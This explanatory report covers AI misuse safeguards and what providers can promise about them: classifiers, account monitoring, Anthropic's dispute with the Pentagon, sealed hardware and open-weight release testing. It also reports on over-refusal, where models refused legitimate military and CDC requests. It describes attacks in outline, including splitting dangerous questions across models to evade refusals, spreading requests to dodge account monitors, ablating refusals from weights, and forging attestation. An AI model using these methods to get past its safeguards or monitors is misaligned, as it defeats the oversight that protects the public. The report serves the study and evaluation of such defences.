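The provider can also place checks around the model that the deployer cannot switch off. For example, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Mythos has more permissive ones, and organisations that do beneficial work in these fields can apply for access through verification programmes.

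These programmes supply evidence about who is asking, which the model cannot get from the conversation. The provider can give a toxicologist's verified employer access to Mythos, while a poisoner who sends the same text has access only to Fable. The provider then has to promise that its verification works, because a poisoner who passes it gets Mythos, the more permissive system.

The previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also had identical weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and that it accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. For biology and hacking, Anthropic's promise to the public therefore depended heavily on the additional safeguards around Fable 5.1.

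The most important of these safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check for dangerous requests and answers during a conversation. SC Media, a security news outlet, reports that Fable 5's safeguards first check the model's internal activations for signs of misuse and then use a classifier.

When a classifier detects a dangerous request, the system usually sends it to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes sending blocked biology requests to Opus 5, which cannot give a malicious user as much help even if it complies. The fallback model also needs testing. The software blogger paddo notes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model.

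Keeping logs lets a provider look beyond a single conversation, though customers give up some confidentiality. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* state that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 require customers to accept 30 days of data retention unless Anthropic expressly authorises an exception. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, by the consultancy Forrester, lists the stated purposes of the rule for the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which include catching new attacks and misuse spread over several requests.

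### How well the classifiers work, and what they cost

The best-documented test of these classifiers began when Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. That is strong evidence that the fix worked, but only for one known technique that Anthropic had trained the classifier to stop.

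Evidence about unknown attacks consists mostly of searches that found nothing serious. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and by September it had found no evidence of a critical one for Fable 5.1. These results are stronger evidence when the provider also states how many hours skilled attackers spent searching. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

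The company therefore leaves what it calls a safety margin by having the classifiers also block requests that are probably harmless. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, and the dangerous ones score above 0.8. If it blocks everything above 0.8, an attacker who finds a wording that lowers the score by 0.1 can get some dangerous requests through. If it blocks everything above 0.5, the same trick lets through only requests that originally scored between 0.5 and 0.6, which are unlikely to be dangerous. But the classifier then also blocks honest users' requests that score between 0.5 and 0.8.

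At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, including justified blocks. The rate was much higher in biology, where the company had deliberately blocked almost all requests. An update in August reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, which mainly helped people with everyday health and educational questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to Opus 5, so Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught dangerous requests, but the announcement gives no figure for how many it missed.

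Classifiers can also interfere with work outside the fields they are meant to guard. The classifier that stopped the Amazon technique flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1. paddo reports that Anthropic attributed the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that interrupted tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The two models have the same weights, so the gap directly measures how much the safeguards lowered the score on that test.

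### Splitting a task into harmless-looking parts

Even a perfect classifier can miss misuse if it judges each request separately, because every request may be harmless on its own. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) describes fraudsters who used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. They asked for things like cover letters and answers to interview questions, as honest applicants do.

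The study tested a version of this attack that combines two models. The attacker runs a weak, unrestricted model locally and has access to a strong hosted model that refuses dangerous requests. The weak model divides a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts, sends them to the strong model, and combines the answers. Brown and colleagues measure what the attacker gains as

uplift = success rate with the strong model's help − success rate of the weak model alone

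This required questions that weak models get wrong and strong models refuse. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing questions about dangerous subjects to make them more harmful. They kept a question only if three strong models agreed on the answer, Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet refused it, and the weak models failed it in at least four of five runs. Of 4,800 candidates, 50 biology questions remained, along with some on cybersecurity.

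The table gives the percentage of the biology questions answered correctly using each attack, with at most 12 calls to the hosted model per question. The middle column shows the most successful of four conventional jailbreaks, and the last column shows an improved version of the splitting attack.

| Hosted model | Direct question | Best jailbreak | Split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
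| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |

GPT-5 resisted conventional jailbreaks far better than the other models, but splitting questions into parts still worked about half the time. A provider that tested only conventional jailbreaks would have greatly overestimated its protection. Refusals did hinder the splitting attack, since GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the parts. Splitting gave worse results than asking directly when a model would have answered the whole question, so the attack's advantage comes from avoiding refusals.

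These figures are a limited measure of real danger. The questions are multiple-choice, so a correct answer is much less than a workable plan, and agreement between three models does not prove the answer right. The researchers also chose questions that the Claude models refused and the weak models failed, which explains part of the pattern. The hosted models date from 2025 or earlier, before Anthropic introduced Fable's safeguards. A classifier that blocks nearly all biology, as Fable 5's did at launch, would probably stop many of the harmless-looking parts too, but it would also block most biologists.

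The provider also has no control over any unrestricted model the attacker uses alongside the hosted one. As unrestricted models improve, the attacker needs fewer and less revealing answers from the hosted model. The provider can limit what its own model contributes, but it cannot promise that the attacker will fail.

### Looking for misuse across an account

The provider has to examine many requests together to detect a split task. Brown and colleagues tested how well Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, recognises single harmful requests. They measured its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the parts of split questions. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

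A monitor that reads a user's latest requests can do better, but an attacker can hide the harmful ones among harmless ones. If 10 of an attacker's 400 requests serve a harmful task and are evenly spread, a monitor that reads the latest 100 will read only two or three of them. Brown and colleagues instead kept up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from the user's whole history and used a larger Llama model to judge them together. This raised the larger model's AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. Mixing in harmless requests still increased false alarms considerably.

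False alarms matter because malicious users are rare. Suppose 10 of a provider's 100,000 users are malicious, and its monitor flags 90% of malicious users and 1% of honest ones. It will flag 9 malicious users and about 1,000 honest ones. A provider that banned everyone flagged would ban about 110 honest users for each malicious one, so it needs further evidence before it closes an account.

This kind of monitoring also works only if the provider can link an attacker's requests to one user. Anthropic reports that distillation campaigns often use thousands of fake accounts, and an attacker who splits up a task could do the same with fewer accounts. Identity checks make extra accounts harder to open, but they don't help if the attacker spreads the parts over several providers, because no single provider then has the full record.

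### Promises a provider can keep

A provider can promise a measured level of resistance to jailbreaks if it describes the whole system it tested, including the classifiers and the fallback model. It might report that experts spent 500 hours attacking the current version, using methods that included splitting a harmful task across several requests, and found no universal jailbreak. It should also publish how often the safeguards block harmless requests, since a classifier can achieve any level of resistance by blocking enough requests. The result no longer applies once the provider changes the classifiers or someone finds a better attack.

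Promises about detection need similar detail. The provider can commit to keeping logs for a stated period, monitoring accounts as well as single requests, and reporting how many test attackers it detected. These promises may not cover customers exempt from data retention, so the provider should state what monitoring still applies to them.

A provider can promise repairs more easily over a hosted API because one server update protects every customer. Anthropic has proposed grading jailbreaks by the capability they add beyond existing tools, the range of tasks they unlock, the effort needed to use them, and how easily others can find them. For the most severe class, it commits to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. It also planned to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock, and has launched a programme through which researchers can submit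 jailbreaks of Fable 5. Customers can check whether the provider meets such commitments, unlike a promise that no jailbreak exists, which nobody can check.

The provider can also suspend one customer or withdraw a model altogether. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to both models. The order followed the Amazon report, although Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the new classifier. A provider can therefore stop all use of a hosted model quickly, but it needs good identity checks to block only some users. Suspension also can't remove harmful answers that customers have already saved.

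## What a developer can promise when the customer runs the model

Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 within days of its release because customers reached the model through servers that Anthropic controlled. Some customers want to run the model on their own systems. A hospital may want to keep patient records on its own network, and an army may need a model on classified systems with no connection to the public internet. What the developer can still promise depends on which powers it hands over along with the model.

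### Three ways to hand over a model

In a dedicated cloud, the customer gets a separate service, but the developer still runs the safeguards around the model. With licensed weights, the developer delivers the model to the customer or a contractor, who runs it. With public weights, an organisation downloads the model and hosts it for its own users, perhaps without the developer's knowledge.

| Power | Dedicated cloud | Licensed weights | Public weights, hosted by an organisation |
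|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the context | Customer, within the developer's limits | Customer | Organisation |
| Changing activations or weights | Developer | Customer, unless the hardware prevents it | Organisation |
| Running classifiers and reading logs | Developer | Customer | Organisation |
| Stopping the running model | Developer or customer | Customer | Organisation |
| Supplying the next version | Developer | Developer | Developer, or the organisation trains its own |

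The biggest change is between the first two arrangements, because a developer that delivers the weights can no longer detect misuse, repair a weakness in the running system or withdraw the model. It can rely only on the model's training and the terms of the contract. Two agreements with the US military show how much this matters.

### OpenAI keeps the safeguards

*Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) describes OpenAI's agreement with the US Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War. OpenAI's models run on classified systems, but only in a dedicated cloud, behind safeguards that OpenAI operates and updates. The company won't supply models without safety training or install models on edge devices, such as a computer inside a drone. OpenAI staff with security clearances also take part in the work. OpenAI doesn't allow the models to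 be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores.

With this arrangement, OpenAI can promise to run classifiers, update them when someone finds a way around them, and end the service if the department breaks the contract. It also claims it can independently verify that nobody crosses the three limits, but it can detect a violation only when it is visible in the text that passes through its systems. An analyst who asks for patterns in a table of phone locations without names sends the same request whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or American protesters.

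OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on an edge device. That is true of a weapon that must work without a data link. But a connected weapon could in principle receive instructions based on a cloud model's output, so there the promise depends on the classifiers, the staff and the contract.

OpenAI's contract allows all lawful purposes, but it forbids the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. A clause added on 2 March 2026 also forbids deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with data bought from commercial sellers. OpenAI has strong means of enforcement, but the limit on weapons is only as strict as the rules it refers to.

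### Anthropic hands over the model

Anthropic had much less control over the models that the same department used. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the arrangement. Since March 2025 the department had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic provided the models but could not see the department's prompts, alter a deployed model or shut it down. Monitoring software gave each prompt a risk score, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

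Apart from the models' training, Anthropic had only a contract to limit how the department used them. Anthropic's usage policy for the department permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either prohibition.

In February 2026 the department demanded that Anthropic permit all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. On 3 March, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

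Under Secretary Emil Michael, writing for the department in a four-page memo, argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also objected that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operations. He later said that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its two prohibitions if the department called to ask for them in real time.

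### Two courts, two definitions

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. By then the government had backed away from the argument about backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin noted that deployed models do not change on their own, and that the department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. She concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism.

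On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the other law by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas focused on the restrictions that Anthropic admitted building into Claude before delivery, and wrote that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. He also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation, which left the department unsure that the model would work when needed. Lin had given the same incident little weight because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had confirmed before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

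Anthropic argued that it had no remote "kill switch". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's reply that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version and that the department cannot use systems "trapped in amber". Katsas had made a similar point at a hearing in May, when he said that the AI the department would need three months later would be totally different, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

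The two laws define the risk differently. The law before Lin concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system. The law before the D.C. Circuit covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny its function. The majority read "manipulate" as skilful control of any kind, so Anthropic's good intentions made no difference.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the words around "manipulate", such as "sabotage", limit it to deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. That reading would exclude a supplier that openly enforces its contract. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, endorses her warning about the majority's reading. It objects that the ruling treats transparent licensing terms as a security threat.

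On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

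OpenAI has more control over its running system than Anthropic had, since it can update its classifiers at any time. Fear of interference during an operation therefore cannot fully explain why the department accepted OpenAI and excluded Anthropic. The clearer difference is that OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" term. The D.C. Circuit found that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the department considered essential.

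The department's concern about reliability still matters for refusal training. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". A refusal that protects the public can also stop a legitimate user in an emergency. A developer can reduce the risk of unexpected refusals by testing the model on the customer's tasks before delivery and reporting what it refuses. Since the delivered weights do not change by themselves, the results stay valid until someone alters the model or how it is used.

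### Encrypted weights and sealed hardware

A developer and a customer may each want proof that the other has not altered the model. Confidential computing can give both of them evidence of this.

Ordinary encryption protects a file only in storage. To run the model, the computer has to decrypt the weights, and an administrator could then copy or edit them in memory. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area that the processor protects even from the machine's own operating system. The processor encrypts the area's memory and blocks other software from reading it. The developer can release the weights to such an environment in six steps:

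1. The developer encrypts the weights, keeps the key and delivers the encrypted file.
2. The customer's processor starts the sealed environment and calculates a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the software.
3. The software in the environment creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. The developer sends it a random number.
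4. The processor signs the hash, the random number and the new public key with a secret key that belongs to the chip.
5. The developer checks the signature against the chipmaker's certificates and compares the hash with its list of approved software. The random number proves that the report is new.
6. If everything matches, the developer encrypts the key to the weights with the new public key. Only the sealed software can decrypt it, unlock the weights and start the model.

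Exchanging the signed report is called remote attestation. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP can protect whole virtual machines this way. Nvidia offers a matching mode on its H100 and later graphics processors, which do most of the computation for large models.

If the seal holds, the customer cannot steer the activations or edit the weights, even though it owns the machine. The approved software could also reject prefill and run a classifier that the customer cannot switch off. The developer could then promise nearly as much as it can over a hosted API, but it would still need the customer's permission to see logs or install updates.

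The developer could keep the power to withdraw the model by issuing keys that expire after, say, 30 days. But this would give the developer a real kill switch, which is what the Pentagon feared. A permanent key would remove the kill switch, but the developer could no longer withdraw the model. The hardware can enforce either choice, so a customer that needs guaranteed service and a developer that needs to be able to stop misuse have to settle this in the contract.

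### What attestation cannot prove

Sealed hardware is weakest against someone who has the machine in their own building. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that places a device costing less than $1,000 between the processor and its memory. They recovered secret signing keys from Intel and AMD systems and used them to forge attestation reports. They also showed that forged reports could undermine Nvidia's protection for AI work. Intel and AMD don't intend their products to stop physical attacks of this kind. On a malicious customer's own premises, sealed hardware therefore only sets a minimum cost for an attack. It offers more protection in a data centre where a third party guards the machines.

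Even a genuine report proves only which model and software ran. Separate tests are needed to show that the model refuses well, and the report cannot show that the context was truthful or the purpose acceptable. A customer can send the approved software an invented conversation history or a false job title, and the processor will sign the same report.

A report could have settled only part of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. It could show that a deployed model was the one the Pentagon had tested, but not how Anthropic would train the next version.

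### When a deployer has good reason to remove refusals

In its California briefs, the government repeatedly mentioned a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The general commercial version of Claude had refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to adapt the model to the agency's work, and the federal court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the result.

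An organisation that hosts public weights can remove refusals itself. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, March 2026) measured how well this works and what its drawbacks are. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and so has a commercial interest in the question. US Army veterans wrote 221 questions that soldiers might realistically and commonly ask but that a model was likely to treat as unsafe. The researchers tested 31 public models and three military ones on these questions.

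Amazon's Nova 2 Lite refused 98.2% of the questions, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b refused 97.0%. DeepSeek R1 refused 25.8% and answered 66.7%, the highest answer rate among the public models. These refusal rates are higher than a soldier would see in ordinary work, because the veterans chose questions likely to trigger refusals. The scoring may also miss some evasive answers, because a judge model examined only the responses that contained typical refusal phrases. The scoring did not measure whether the answers were correct.

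Training gpt-oss-20b on military material did not lead it to answer more of the questions. EdgeRunner 20B, the company's version, answered 3.0%, the same share as the original. FitzGerald and colleagues then applied directional ablation, using a tool that searched 10,000 combinations of settings. The table shows four of the resulting edits, with a nearly unchanged version in the first row. The general harmful prompts come from the set the tool used in its search. Losses are relative, so a 10% loss would turn a score of 80 into 72.

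| Military questions answered | General harmful prompts refused | Loss on military tests | Loss on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 95% | 0.3% | None |
| 69.5% | 57% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| 88.2% | 40% | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| 93.1% | 10% | 14.3% | 5.6% |
| 82.7% | 4% | 34.2% | 10.3% |

A moderate edit made the model far more useful to soldiers with little loss of performance. Raising the share of questions it answered from 70% to 93% caused a much larger loss, and the most aggressive edit damaged the model so badly that it answered fewer questions than a milder one did. The losses also varied by subject. At the 93.1% setting, the model's score fell by 4% on a cybersecurity test but by 24% on one about the C-130 transport aircraft.

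Edits that removed unwanted refusals usually removed wanted ones too, as the second column shows and as Young also found. FitzGerald and colleagues would prefer to keep many safety behaviours in military models, including those that guard against impersonation and the exposure of personal information, but ablation does not let a deployer select behaviours that precisely. They propose training military models without the unwanted safety data, but few organisations could afford that.

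Choosing a different base model may be easier than editing refusals out. EdgeRunner Medium, which the company built on Mistral Small 3.2, answered 63.7% of the questions without ablation, nearly as many as the smaller model answered after the moderate edit. A deployer with a legitimate need can therefore compare existing models or ask the developer for a suitable version first.

If it does edit a model, it should not rely on the editing tool's own measurements. An edited version of Gemma 3 12B refused only 7 of the tool's 100 test prompts, and its predictions on the tool's harmless prompts hardly changed. Yet its average score on general tests fell by 12.3%, and its score on a set of very difficult science questions fell by 27.8%.

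### What refusal does for a cooperative deployer

Most organisations that run their own models don't want to misuse them, so refusal mainly protects them from their own users. A bank that hosts a model for 5,000 employees can expect some of them to try a forbidden request out of curiosity or anger. Few will know how to write a prefill, and none will have the weights if the bank restricts access properly. The model's default behaviour will stop many of these attempts.

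Refusal can also catch honest mistakes. An employee may ask for a combined list of customers' home addresses and health conditions without realising that privacy law forbids it. A model that declines and explains why gives the employee a chance to reconsider. One of Anthropic's concerns about surveillance was a mistake of this kind, in which Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

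The deployer keeps these benefits only if it retests the model after every change. Such changes include a new system prompt, further training, a steering vector, a compressed version of the weights, a connection to a search tool, and serving software that accepts conversation histories from the user's browser. Their effects are hard to predict. Military training left EdgeRunner 20B's refusals almost unchanged, whereas fine-tuning on harmless text and steering towards a data format have weakened refusals in other models.

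As with steering vectors, the tests should include plain harmful requests, simple attacks, and requests from the organisation's own work that the model should answer. They should use the same system prompt and tools that the organisation's users will have.

The number of test requests limits what the deployer can conclude. If the true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 300, that chance is about 5%. Seeing no harmful answers in 300 requests is therefore good evidence that the rate is below about 1% for requests of the same kind. Seeing none in 30 requests only supports a limit of about 10%.

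The developer can publish its test requests, its scoring method and the hash of the weights it tested. It can then promise that an unmodified copy, run with a stated system prompt and settings, will refuse at about the measured rate. If the deployer changes the weights, system prompt or settings, the deployer has to make its own promise to its users, based on its own tests.

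## What can be promised once the weights are public

Unlike a private licensee, someone who downloads public weights has signed no contract and is unknown to the developer. Anyone can download the weights, then write the model's context, steer its activations, edit its weights and leave out the outside safeguards. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI, divides these users into four groups: ordinary users who rely on published tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources like a developer's own. A hosted provider can choose which of them to serve, but a public release reaches all four groups at once.

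Differences in skill matter less once people share edited models. Suppose an expert needs 40 hours to remove a model's refusals, and 10,000 people then download the edited copy. That is about 14 seconds of work per user. The effort needed to remove refusals therefore protects the public only until one person does the work and publishes the result.

The developer cannot recall copies of the weights once they are public, and a corrected version helps only those who choose to install it. Before release, the developer therefore has to establish whatever it wants to promise about misuse.

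### How edited models spread

Removing a model's safeguards once took time and deep expertise, but the public radio station WYSU (2026) reported in May that it had recently become much easier and more popular. In July, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the news site Transformer, counted more than 6,500 models with safeguards removed on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The count relies on uploaders tagging their own models with terms such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", and it probably includes several versions of the same model.

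A single edit can reach many people. In June 2026 Hugging Face listed 437,000 downloads for one uncensored version of a small Gemma 4 model. The download count may exceed the number of users, since one person or automated system can download a file many times.

Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to gain unauthorised access to computers or generate malicious code. It is unclear whether that covers a general-purpose model that has only had its refusals removed. In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 whose creator had advertised it for offensive hacking, but Stokel-Walker found similar models still available, and Hugging Face did not explain the difference. The developer of one editing tool told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals just turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, replied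 in effect that a determined criminal could make the edit anyway, but offering the result to everyone is a different matter. Arditi, whose research made the edit possible, feels "a bit torn".

The largest models need expensive hardware, which keeps many people from running an edited copy themselves. Hosting services remove that obstacle. In September 2026, Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* described a Palo Alto startup that had removed the refusals from GLM-5.3. Customers can use its models through a web browser or an API, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. They need neither the skill to edit a model nor a machine that can run it. The company argues that security teams have to reproduce attacks to defend against them, and that ordinary models refuse to help.

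Such a service is again a hosted API, with a provider that could keep logs, check identities and close accounts. This one sets some limits, and told Gizmodo that its models won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. The original developer has no say in those limits. *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, therefore argues that legal obligations should extend to companies that host models for others.

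### Why the test has to start without refusals

Someone will probably remove the model's refusals and share the result, so a developer learns little about misuse from testing the model only as shipped. For example, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss scored zero on one set of long-form biology questions because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained away the refusals and trained the model further in biology, it scored above human experts.

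Dombrowski and colleagues define the safety gap as the amount by which their estimate of a model's effective dangerous capability (accuracy times compliance) rises once the safeguards are gone. Suppose refusal training holds two models to 5% compliance, and an edit raises both to 95%. If the smaller model answers 30% of the technical questions correctly, its gap is 0.30 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.27. If the larger one answers 70% correctly, its gap is 0.63, even though both models refused equally often before the edit.

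Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in two families of open models, Llama 3 with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 72 billion. The gap was wider in larger models. They also found that directional ablation, the cheaper attack, preserved the quality of answers to harmless questions better than harmful fine-tuning did. Their measure is only a proxy, because it combines multiple-choice accuracy with willingness to answer a separate set of open questions. There was no public benchmark of realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, and publishing one could itself be dangerous.

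### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and computer security. Wallace and colleagues call this malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's most effective reinforcement learning methods.

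They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without lowering its general ability. For biology, they then trained it on specialist datasets and on laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors, teaching it to search the web as it reasoned. For computer security, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

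OpenAI compared the results with those of its closed model o3, which it had judged to be below the "High" threshold in its safety policy for both biology and cybersecurity. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. If the worst version of gpt-oss did no better than o3 with its refusals removed, OpenAI could argue that gpt-oss was below the threshold too. The team also compared gpt-oss with three open models that anyone could already download: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

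In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the others. It was still much worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. On four further tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It also did worse than o3 in computer security.

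In biology, gpt-oss generally outperformed the other open models, though often by a small margin. The comparison probably exaggerates its lead, because Wallace and colleagues did not give the other models the same malicious training. They concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already publicly available but would not substantially advance it. OpenAI says these findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

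This is much better evidence for a promise about public weights than any refusal rate, because it tests the model after the kind of edit an attacker would make. But it is still a company's assessment of its own product, and it measures what one team achieved with the methods of mid-2025. Better training methods or search tools could later make the model more capable, and OpenAI cannot withdraw the weights.

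### Who publishes such tests

Few developers publish anything similar. In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found that Meta said it had assessed Llama for weapons risks but reported neither methods nor results. Alibaba's report on Qwen2.5 included a brief test of how often the model complied with harmful requests, apparently with its safeguards intact, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation of R1. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues still knew of no exception other than gpt-oss.

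Outsiders have run some of the most informative tests of Z.AI's 2026 models. The non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and military uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, so an attacker would not have needed to modify it. Anthropic, a competitor, tested the newer GLM-5.3 in September. Stokel-Walker reports that the model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests after Anthropic removed the model's safety restrictions. In separate tests, it wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts.

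Z.AI ran its own safety evaluations before publishing GLM-5.3's weights. The framework it wrote with Concordia AI calls worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning necessary for open releases, but includes no such results for GLM-5.3. OpenAI's 2025 study therefore remains the main public example of a developer testing its own open model this way.

### Marginal risk

A dangerous ability in an open model does not by itself show that the release makes the world more dangerous. If criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, one more source may change little. Marginal risk is the difference:

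marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Nobody can observe the world both with and without a model's release, so developers estimate the added risk by comparing the model's capabilities with a baseline, and the result depends on which baseline they choose. For example, a new open model might answer 65% of dangerous questions correctly once someone has removed its refusals, while the best existing open model, edited in the same way, answers 60%. A closed model could answer 80%, but its safeguards let through only one dangerous request in ten, so an attacker gets correct answers to about 8%.

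The release adds 5 percentage points over the existing open model, 57 over what an attacker can get from the closed model, and nothing over the closed model's full ability. A developer who wants to show that a release is harmless can choose the last comparison, but it is fair only if attackers can defeat the closed model's safeguards. OpenAI's comparison with o3 without refusals depends on that assumption, which was more plausible in 2025 than it is for models behind classifiers like Fable's.

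The existing open model is usually the better baseline for a malicious user, but measuring against it lets small increases accumulate. Suppose a regulator allows any release that adds no more than 5 points to the best open model. Ten developers could each add 4 points in turn, raising public capability by 40 points without breaking the rule. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns of this effect and asks developers to review periodically whether the accumulated change calls for a different threshold. A limit on absolute capability would also catch the accumulated increase.

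### How far open models are behind

When open models lag closed ones, a developer of closed models can keep a new ability behind safeguards for a while before anyone can download an equivalent model. Estimates of that period vary. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the scores of leading open models on a broad index of benchmarks and found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached each score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Writing for the research group Epoch AI in October, Barry had estimated a longer lag in computer security in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The table compares these figures with an earlier general estimate from Epoch AI and the July estimate by AISI.

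| Source and month in 2026 | Ability | Open models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General | Best available since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July | Computer security | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October | Computer security | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December | General | Amazon Ergo, the best US model | 177 days |

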